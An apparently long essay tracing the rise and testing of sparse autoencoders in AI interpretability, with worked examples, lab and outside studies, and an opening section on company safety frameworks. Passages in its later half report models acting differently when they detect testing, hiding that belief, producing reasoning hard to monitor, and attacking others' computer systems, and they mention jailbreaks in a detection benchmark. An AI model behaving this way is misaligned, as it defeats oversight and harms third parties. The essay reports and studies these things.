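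In 2022 Anthropic's interpretability team published a possible explanation, known as superposition. A model needs to represent more concepts, or features, than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. There are too many directions for all of them to be fully separate, so the features interfere with one another. The interference is tolerable because most features are absent from any given piece of text.

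If this explanation is right, interpreting a model means recovering the directions from the activations. Common statistical tools such as principal component analysis find no more directions than there are neurons, which is too few.

### How the method works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations. It takes a list of activations x and processes it in two steps:

- Encoder: z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
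- Decoder: x' = W_d z + b_d

W_e and W_d are tables of learned weights, and b_e and b_d are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, usually many more than x has, and most should be zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so x' is a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength in z.

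Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖x − x'‖² + λ Σ z

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, grows with the total strength of the active features. The columns of W_d are usually kept at length 1. Otherwise training could lower the loss by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate, without finding better features.

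An invented model has two neurons and three features. Korean text has the direction (1, 0), academic citations (−0.6, 0.8) and web requests (−0.6, −0.8). Both neurons are polysemantic. For example, the first neuron's activation rises with Korean text and falls with the other two features. In this example, the autoencoder has learned these directions and uses them in its encoder and decoder, with zero offsets and λ = 0.1.

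A citation of strength 2 produces the activations x = (−1.2, 1.6). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives −1.2, 2.0 and −0.56, and ReLU turns these into z = (0, 2, 0). One active feature with a clear meaning now represents what was spread across two ambiguous neurons. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8), which is exactly x, so the reconstruction error is zero and the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

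The penalty is needed because other combinations fit equally well. Strengths of 1.2, 3 and 1 also add up to x, but they give a loss of 0.52. Without the penalty, both descriptions would have a loss of zero.

The method works best when few features are active at once. If Korean text and a citation are both present with strength 1, for example, then x = (0.4, 0.8) and z = (0.4, 0.4, 0). The autoencoder identifies the right two features but underestimates the strength of both, because their directions partly cancel, and the loss is 0.368.

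A real autoencoder has to learn the directions from millions or billions of examples, without labels. Researchers then work out what each feature means, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Both steps require white-box access to the model.

### From artificial data to GPT-4

In the 1990s, neuroscientists were already describing signals as sums of a few items from a large dictionary. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, applied the idea to superposition in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, and an autoencoder recovered those features almost completely, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary. Their results on a small language model were inconclusive, but they published early so that others could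 build on the work.

Conjecture was outside the frontier labs but in close contact with one of them, Anthropic. Its report cites Anthropic's work on superposition as its motivation and thanks Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, for comments. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers rebuilt the artificial-data experiment and shared their own version. *Replication*, the forum post announcing that version, reports that Bricken had also repeated the experiment.

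In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported success with sparse autoencoders on real language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They were affiliated with EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), the MATS fellowship, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, and the paper listed Gmail contact addresses. They used the 70-million and 410-million parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open models.

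The researchers scored each feature using a method OpenAI had developed. A language model described the text that activated the feature, then used that description to predict the feature's activity on other text. In the early layers, the autoencoder's features scored well above single neurons and the directions found by older statistical methods, but this advantage almost vanished in the last layer. One feature was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next, as in a possessive.

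Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. They credited Conjecture's report and Cunningham's paper as independent work on the same approach.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on a model in commercial use, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but about 65% of these were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). The live features included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, and deception. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a model can have a feature for lying without tending to lie. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the 2023 paper, had by then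 joined Anthropic and was a co-author.

OpenAI followed in June 2024 with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. They kept only the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero, which controls sparsity directly and makes the λ term unnecessary. Only 7% of the features were dead. However, the reconstruction was still missing a lot. When they substituted it for the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

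In August Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a collection of autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Earlier work on modern models had usually covered one place in one layer, according to the paper. *Gemma Scope* covers every layer of two models and a few layers of a third, so that researchers can trace how features in one layer affect those in the next.

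### What outsiders could reuse

| Date | Team | Models studied | What others could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Conjecture | Artificial data and a small language model | A description of the method |
| September 2023 | EleutherAI, MATS and others | Pythia (open) | Code |
| October 2023 | Anthropic | A one-layer model | A feature browser and advice on training |
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet (closed) | Examples of features and details of the training method |
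| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 (closed) and GPT-2 small (open) | Code, autoencoders for GPT-2 small and a feature viewer |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 (open) | Over 2,000 trained autoencoders, a tutorial and an online demo |

People outside Anthropic built some of the tools. According to LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, a list of forum posts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind posted an open-source replication of Anthropic's paper on 23 October 2023, 19 days after it appeared. This made the method easier for everyone to use. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, and SAE-VIS, another shared tool, followed in March 2024.

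Gemma Scope did the most to reduce the computing power researchers needed to work with sparse autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues note that linear probes and steering vectors take little computing power to make, whereas a full set of sparse autoencoders takes a great deal, which had limited research outside industry. Theirs took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and required about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of stored activations. Anyone could then download the results under a licence that allows reuse. Google released a second collection in 2025. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

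These releases affected what was worth studying. A free dictionary makes the next project on sparse autoencoders much easier but does little for a project on, say, the theory of agency. In Kitcher's terms, the lab did the work needed for one method to reach critical mass. The lab may have drawn people to an agenda by giving something away, whereas critics usually argue that labs narrow the field by withholding access.

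Outsiders could repeat the method on Pythia, GPT-2 or Gemma, but they couldn't check the results for Claude 3 Sonnet because its weights were closed. Templeton and colleagues also did not disclose the model's size and left the units off some charts. Lieberum and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on proprietary models are harder for others to build on.

### The size of the wave

The best source for the number of papers is a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. It includes 1 study from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as a growth curve. They selected the studies for a critical review and searched mainly from 2024 onwards. They also dated each study by its latest published version, so a 2024 preprint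 counts towards 2025 if a conference published it that year.

Even allowing for that delay, most of the studies came after the labs' large projects, since 86% are dated 2025 or later. Much of the research was about sparse autoencoders themselves. Lamsiyah and colleagues put 61 of the 138 studies under the design of dictionaries or methods for working with features, and only 17 under safety and alignment.

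Workshop data is less useful. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, report 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, but don't give a separate figure for sparse autoencoders. They also suspect that AI writing tools account for a significant part of the recent growth.

The programme for the first workshop, held at ICML (2024), a leading machine-learning conference, suggests that the method was prominent that summer but that the field had plenty of other subjects. The organisers named sparse autoencoders under one of six suggested topics and said they were "particularly excited" about work that built on them. Of the five papers that won prizes or honourable mentions, one was about dictionary learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk later that year, Nanda (2024) called the method "a big focus" of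 recent work.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) put the number of full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability at perhaps 50 worldwide, including 17 at Anthropic. *Sparse Coding*, a page of Arb Research's 2025 review, estimates 50 to 100 full-time staff for that agenda alone. The estimates come from different people using different definitions, so the increase is uncertain. But if both are roughly right, this one method had as many full-time staff in 2025 as all of mechanistic interpretability had 18 months earlier.

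Sparse coding was still a minority of interpretability research, with 22% of the interpretability papers and posts in the 2025 review and 11% to 13% of the estimated staff (comparing low estimates with low and high with high). These figures fit an agenda that produces many papers per person, as one would expect once the expensive part of the work is free to download.

### What it displaced

The clearest case of one approach replacing another happened inside Anthropic, before sparse autoencoders spread through the field. Bricken and colleagues first hoped to build models without superposition, so that each neuron would have one meaning. They removed the superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

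Anthropic's researchers explain why training can favour neurons that respond to more than one feature, using a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two. Anthropic stopped trying to train models without such neurons because of this argument and failed experiments, which are the right kind of reasons for a field to narrow. It later returned to the idea, and in April 2024 it was setting up a small working group on model designs that are easier to interpret.

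After that, scaling up sparse autoencoders became "a major priority" for Anthropic's interpretability team, according to Templeton and colleagues. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling them to larger models and studying their basic science. Both teams must have had less time for other methods, but neither names a project it gave up.

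It is hard to show that sparse autoencoders displaced other methods across the field. Interpretability was growing so quickly that work on sparse autoencoders could expand without anyone leaving another topic, and other methods were still well represented in the 2025 review. No one can measure how many newcomers would have chosen something else if the dictionaries had not been free. No source gives each method's share before 2023, so even a relative decline in older methods is a guess.

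### Promising result or lab fashion

Researchers had good reasons to work on sparse autoencoders in late 2023. The method addressed a recognised problem, and two groups had independently obtained encouraging results on language models within weeks of each other. The next experiments had clear aims, such as testing whether the method worked on a large model, which it did. Researchers also checked one another's claims. Google DeepMind's team tried Anthropic's proposed fix for dead features and found that it did worse than the older remedy. The team also tested several other recommendations and adopted only one.

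Ideas about sparse autoencoders moved into the frontier labs as well as out of them, which makes it harder to argue that the labs simply set a fashion. Conjecture published the method before any frontier lab did, and Cunningham and colleagues had results on real models before Anthropic's paper. Google DeepMind's team cited autoencoders trained by outsiders on Pythia and GPT-2 as the inspiration for some of its own.

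But the labs influenced both the method's origin and its spread. Anthropic had defined the problem that Conjecture set out to solve, and the method became widespread only after Anthropic took it up. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the many young researchers Nanda mentored. This is one researcher's impression, but it is consistent with the publication record, since Nanda is an author of 12 of the 40-odd papers listed in *Sparse Coding*. The essay also mentions Golden Gate Claude, a version of the chatbot that Anthropic released briefly with the bridge feature turned up, so that it talked about the bridge constantly.

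The publication dates don't show how much Anthropic's prestige mattered, because Cunningham's paper and Anthropic's appeared so close together that either could have caused any later growth. For most of a year after Conjecture's report, the method attracted little beyond a few replications, which is a small hint that prestige mattered. But the evidence from language models was also weak then, so researchers had less reason to follow up on the method.

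Cunningham's move to Anthropic resembles the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner described in drug research, but hiring someone who has just had a good result is also normal. Either way, the move brought a leading outside researcher into the lab and put the lab's resources behind sparse autoencoder research.

There is a stronger case that fashion drove the scale of investment in sparse autoencoders than that it drove the original interest. By 2024 researchers had shown that sparse autoencoders found features people could understand, but not that these features were more useful for safety than tools that took fewer resources. Google DeepMind's team made sparse autoencoders its main work while saying it was uncertain how useful the research would be for safety. In the team's comparison with ordinary steering vectors, a single feature was better at making GPT-2 XL sound angry, but a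 set of hand-picked features was worse at making it talk about weddings. Lieberum and colleagues called the technique "immature" and noted that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of quality.

In Zollman's model, it matters whether the alternatives get a fair test before most people commit to one approach, and with sparse autoencoders the commitment came first. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced *SAEBench*, a shared benchmark with eight measures, because most earlier work had relied on indirect measures of "unclear practical relevance". By then Google DeepMind had paid for the dictionaries, and broader tests, including one on models with random weights, were only beginning to appear.

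## Controlled tests of sparse autoencoders and what followed

Until the end of 2024, researchers mostly judged a sparse autoencoder by how closely it reconstructed a model's activations and how few features it needed. Neither measure shows whether the features are useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) knew of only two papers in which the method had lost to an alternative on a practical task. In one, single neurons separated facts about geography better. In the other, existing methods were better at making a model forget knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They also knew of three successes, each a detailed study of a single example. Between January and March 2025, six papers put the method through much harder tests.

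### Checks on the features themselves

If an autoencoder finds concepts that a model has learned, it should find far less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model then described each feature and used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, so the measure can detect some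 failures.

The result discredits the score more than the method. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, while features from trained networks became less tied to single words in the later layers. The paper's first version, from January 2025, had the bolder title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, whereas the later title identifies the metrics as the problem.

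In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI repeated the training of sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. When they trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features, the type OpenAI had used on GPT-4, were less consistent than the older type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

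Leask and Bussmann (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reached a similar view by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They moved features from a large dictionary into a small one. Some of these improved the small dictionary's reconstruction, so it must have been missing information. They also trained an autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder, and found that features in large dictionaries often split into combinations of features from smaller ones. A feature for Einstein, for instance, might split into features for physics, Germany and fame. The entries in large dictionaries therefore aren't basic units. They suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, or looking for basic units some other way.

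A dictionary can have all these faults and still be useful. The other three papers compared dictionaries with simpler tools on practical tasks.

### Detecting a concept

The standard tool for detection is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and compares it with a threshold. Researchers train it on examples labelled for one property, such as whether a request is harmful. They usually score it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

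A probe can outperform an autoencoder even when the autoencoder works as intended. The earlier invented model has two neurons and features for Korean text, academic citations and web requests. One task could be to distinguish technical passages, half of them citations and half web requests, from Korean ones. "Technical" is a real property of the text, but the autoencoder's dictionary has no single feature for it. The citation feature is active on half of the technical passages and on nothing else, so its AUC is 0.75. A probe needs only the first neuron, which is negative for all technical passages and positive for Korean ones, so its AUC is 1.

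Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Three of the five authors were at MIT, and the other two, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and senior author Neel Nanda, were at Google DeepMind. The project was part of the MATS fellowship. The team gathered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether one sentence implied another. They did most of the work on Gemma 2 9B with the free Gemma Scope dictionaries, and repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B.

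For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared it with five standard methods that used the raw activations, including a linear probe. To imitate a practitioner, they tried every method, kept the one that did best on a validation set, and recorded its score on separate test examples. They did this with and without the autoencoder classifiers among the options. If autoencoders add anything, the test score should be higher when they are included.

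With plenty of data, the procedure chose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Autoencoders did not meaningfully raise the average score when examples were scarce, one class was rare or many labels were wrong. They also did worse on eight tasks where the test prompts differed in style or language from the training prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French.

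An Anthropic team reported in October 2024 that classifiers built on autoencoder features did slightly better than probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect the comparison was too easy on the autoencoders. In their own tests, autoencoders won on 2.2% of tasks when both methods used only the last token of each prompt. Their share rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder could use the whole prompt and the probe could not, then fell to 8.7% once the baselines also had a good way of using the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check the original result directly because they lacked access to Anthropic's dataset.

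Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own test in March 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). The team wanted to detect harmful requests even when users disguise them with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, using jailbreaks absent from training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a dangerous request followed by an instruction to put the text in capitals rather than answer it.

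The team expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to perform best on unfamiliar prompts, because they would be less able to pick up accidental quirks of the training data. Instead, a linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B did better, scoring over 0.999 on those prompts. The best single feature scored lower, and classifiers with five or more features came close but still lost more than the probe did when the prompts changed. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. Some of the loss came from the reconstruction itself. A probe trained on activations reconstructed by Gemma Scope lost under 0.002 of AUC on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

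The autoencoders did help the team clean its training data. Their features revealed that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while some harmless ones contained questions. The researchers removed such clues before comparing the methods. This probably improved the linear probe too, so the autoencoders probably contributed to its near-perfect score, which was higher than their own. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary probe could expose similar faults in a dataset.

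### Steering a model

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. Seven of its eight authors were at Stanford, and none was at a frontier lab. The tests used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

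| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

"Difference in means" is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. It takes very little computing power, and it beat the autoencoder at both tasks. Prompting the model to include the concept worked far better than any steering method that changes activations. But the autoencoder steered better than the linear probe, so probes are not better at everything.

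The detection scores also depend heavily on labels. The concept list came from automated descriptions of Gemma Scope features, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions explain at least part of the autoencoder's poor performance. Choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

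Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, took up this point 16 months later in *Steering LLMs?* They selected and labelled the features with a supervised method and got steering scores close to those of LoRA, so the features were evidently better than their labels had suggested. But prompting beat LoRA at all four layers in the original benchmark, so autoencoders that matched LoRA would still score below prompting. A supervised pipeline also gives up some of the main attraction of autoencoders, which is finding features without anyone specifying them in advance.

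### Were the tasks fair?

In the discussion under the post, Sam Marks of Anthropic objected to how DeepMind's team had interpreted its probing results. Marks argued that even a flawless dictionary might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar prompts. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, which could be false however good the dictionary was. Smith and colleagues largely conceded this, writing that they had become much less sure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this task.

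One team member replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it counts against autoencoders if a probe can do it and they can't. This is a good reason to use the probe, but a weaker reason to think the autoencoder's dictionary is missing a concept, because harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, like "technical" in the invented example.

Marks would rather test interpretability where nobody has labelled data that separates wanted from unwanted behaviour. One of Marks's experiments used a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies, trained on data in which gender and profession coincide. A researcher can find the features for gender and switch them off without any examples labelled by gender, which a probe for gender would need. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than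 it had seemed, but still expects harder versions to require interpretability.

Researchers agree more about using autoencoders for exploration. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called them "pretty great" for suggesting explanations that a researcher did not expect, but said they performed worse than steering vectors and linear probes when the researcher already knew which concept to look for. A 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues makes the same distinction in its title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Autoencoders' advantage over other methods is uncertain even for exploration. They helped teams uncover the hidden goal in Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise, but Marks, who co-led it, says that searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline.

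Circuit tracing is the most ambitious exploratory use. It relies on transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a layer's computation instead of reproducing its activations. Researchers link features from many layers into a graph that shows how they influence one another. Anthropic published major work of this kind in the same week as DeepMind's negative results. DeepMind's team later listed among the successes of this family of methods the discovery that models plan ahead.

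In the discussion with Marks, a member of that team welcomed the Anthropic papers, partly because their approach no longer depended on having found a model's true units. The researcher was unsure, though, whether such tools suggest better explanations than methods that need no access to a model's internals. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders would transform the field any more than autoencoders had.

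### Who made the correction, and how long it took

| Posted | Subject of the test | Authors | Ties to a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Steering and detection | Mostly Stanford | Used Google DeepMind's dictionaries; thanked Nanda for advice |
| January 2025 | Random networks | Bristol | No lab authors |
| January 2025 | Repeated training runs | EleutherAI | No lab authors |
| February 2025 | Completeness and basic units | Led by Leask and Bussmann | Both had designed new autoencoders with Nanda |
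| February 2025 | Detection on 113 tasks | MIT and Google DeepMind | Two of five authors, including the senior author |
| March 2025 | Harmful intent | Google DeepMind | All authors |

Insiders, outsiders and mixed teams reached compatible conclusions within about three months. Some of the critics had helped build the method. Rajamanoharan had designed two widely used types of autoencoder and worked on Gemma Scope, and Nanda had probably done more than anyone to draw newcomers to the subject. Their negative results are more convincing because they had strong reason to hope for positive ones.

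The outside teams needed open weights, and all six papers used open models. The Stanford and MIT researchers also used Gemma Scope, so the free dictionaries that helped spread the method also made it easier to test. No outside team ran a comparable test on the dictionaries that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

DeepMind decided to put less effort into autoencoders almost 18 months after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. That was quick compared with the two decades for which researchers neglected the bacterial theory of ulcers, but it could have been quicker, since linear probes and differences in means were already familiar in 2023. DeepMind's team says it learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders would lead to an interpretable account of a model's activations. It spent that time improving the trade-off between reconstruction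 and sparsity, which, like the irregular heartbeats in the drug trials, was easy to measure. However, few people would have been persuaded by a test in which a poor autoencoder lost on a tiny model, and good autoencoders for a capable open model became freely available only in August 2024, seven months before DeepMind's decision.

### From full understanding to practical tasks

DeepMind's team changed course for several reasons. Smith and colleagues call their probing results disheartening but insufficient by themselves to justify the change. They also cite the failures at steering and unlearning, the known flaws in the features, and how rarely autoencoders had beaten a good baseline outside contrived settings. They speculate that the field had "somewhat" overinvested in the method. They do not advise everyone to stop, and they suggest that future work look for the causes of the failures.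 The team turned to comparing models before and after training, studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length.

On 1 December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues turned that decision into a general programme, which they call pragmatic interpretability. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they argue that researchers should start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable stand-in for it on today's models, and try the simplest methods first. The team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks as its main goal, although it still calls that "one bet among several". They also urge more researchers in universities and industry to take the same approach.

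Its opening example came from Anthropic, which found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misbehaviour in tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference in activations between one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised misbehaviour to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them. The experiment needed white-box access to a closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic could have run it without the company's help.

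Anthropic announced a similar change of direction a year after DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had shifted to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on how models think at different levels of abstraction.

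The reasons Lindsey gives first concern the models rather than the tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to explain real incidents, including attacks by its models on other people's computer systems. These are reasons to want interpretability soon, and they would apply even if sparse autoencoders had passed every test.

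DeepMind was therefore first to step back from autoencoders and first to announce the broader change. It is less clear that Anthropic followed its lead, since DeepMind had modelled its programme on Anthropic's audit. Anthropic also kept working on dictionaries throughout. In May 2026 it published a way to predict which features will steer a model, and in June it called autoencoders a valuable tool and introduced a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation.

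### More methods, similar aims

Research on sparse autoencoders has also continued elsewhere. Nearly half of the studies in the survey described earlier are dated 2026, though some probably began before the negative results. Researchers are still examining the method's weak points. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) is about whether features are reproducible, the problem Paulo and Belrose raised. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) builds on papers from both sides of the argument.

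Researchers now have more alternatives to autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes three main families of current tools: learned features, such as those from autoencoders and transcoders; directions, such as probes and steering vectors; and separate models that describe activations in ordinary language. Nobody has published figures for how many researchers moved from one family to another, so we can't tell how evenly the work is spread.

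Two of the most prominent newer methods come from Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those words. The method is again trained for reconstruction, which proved a poor guide to how useful sparse autoencoders were. But this time the first paper included a practical test, in which AI agents with the tool did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic also used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

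The second is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In October 2026 Anthropic published an improved version that uses an idea from the R-lens, a variant posted on the forum LessWrong.

Anthropic released code and ready-made versions of both tools for open models, as DeepMind had done with Gemma Scope. This could start another wave of research on a method that a lab chose, although early tests against baselines make it easier to notice if the method performs poorly. Researchers have also moved towards the labs. Subhash Kantamneni, joint first author of the sceptical study of 113 tasks, is now a lead author at Anthropic, and his co-first author, Joshua Engels, helped write DeepMind's December 2025 post.

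The biggest challenge to the labs' approach came in November 2026 from Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, which questioned the reason for using dictionaries at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, the idea that networks pack many unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In one much-studied image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes most of this to flaws in the model's design and to weak tools, and reports that after ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for language models.

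Shone and Dunlap, working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, published supporting evidence 13 days after Tigges and colleagues. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons also detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

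If these findings hold up, researchers gave up on single neurons too early, much as most ulcer researchers gave up on bacteria after one misleading study. The comparison is imperfect because Shone and Dunlap relied on the Jacobian lens, which didn't exist when the field turned to dictionaries. The new results also need outside testing. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which texts Goodfire used, and whether its explanations would still work on jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. It also points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques apply to models whose designs are secret.

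The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher.

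## Company safety frameworks and the evaluations built around them

Labs helped spread sparse autoencoders by publishing results and giving away tools. They can influence the study of dangerous capabilities more directly, because they decide which test results matter under their rules. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which are policies that tie measured dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Outside evaluators largely test for the dangers that companies list, but they also helped write those lists.

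### From a danger to a test

A framework identifies a way a model could cause severe harm, then sets a threshold of ability at which the company must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

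According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in September 2026, which requires stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

A company with such a rule needs a test, but the threshold describes what a model could do in the world, so evaluators have to measure a stand-in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which describes how the company meets its legal duties, acknowledges that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't prove that it has. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on "early warning evaluations", for which the company sets an alert level meant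 to be triggered if a model might reach the threshold before the next full assessment.

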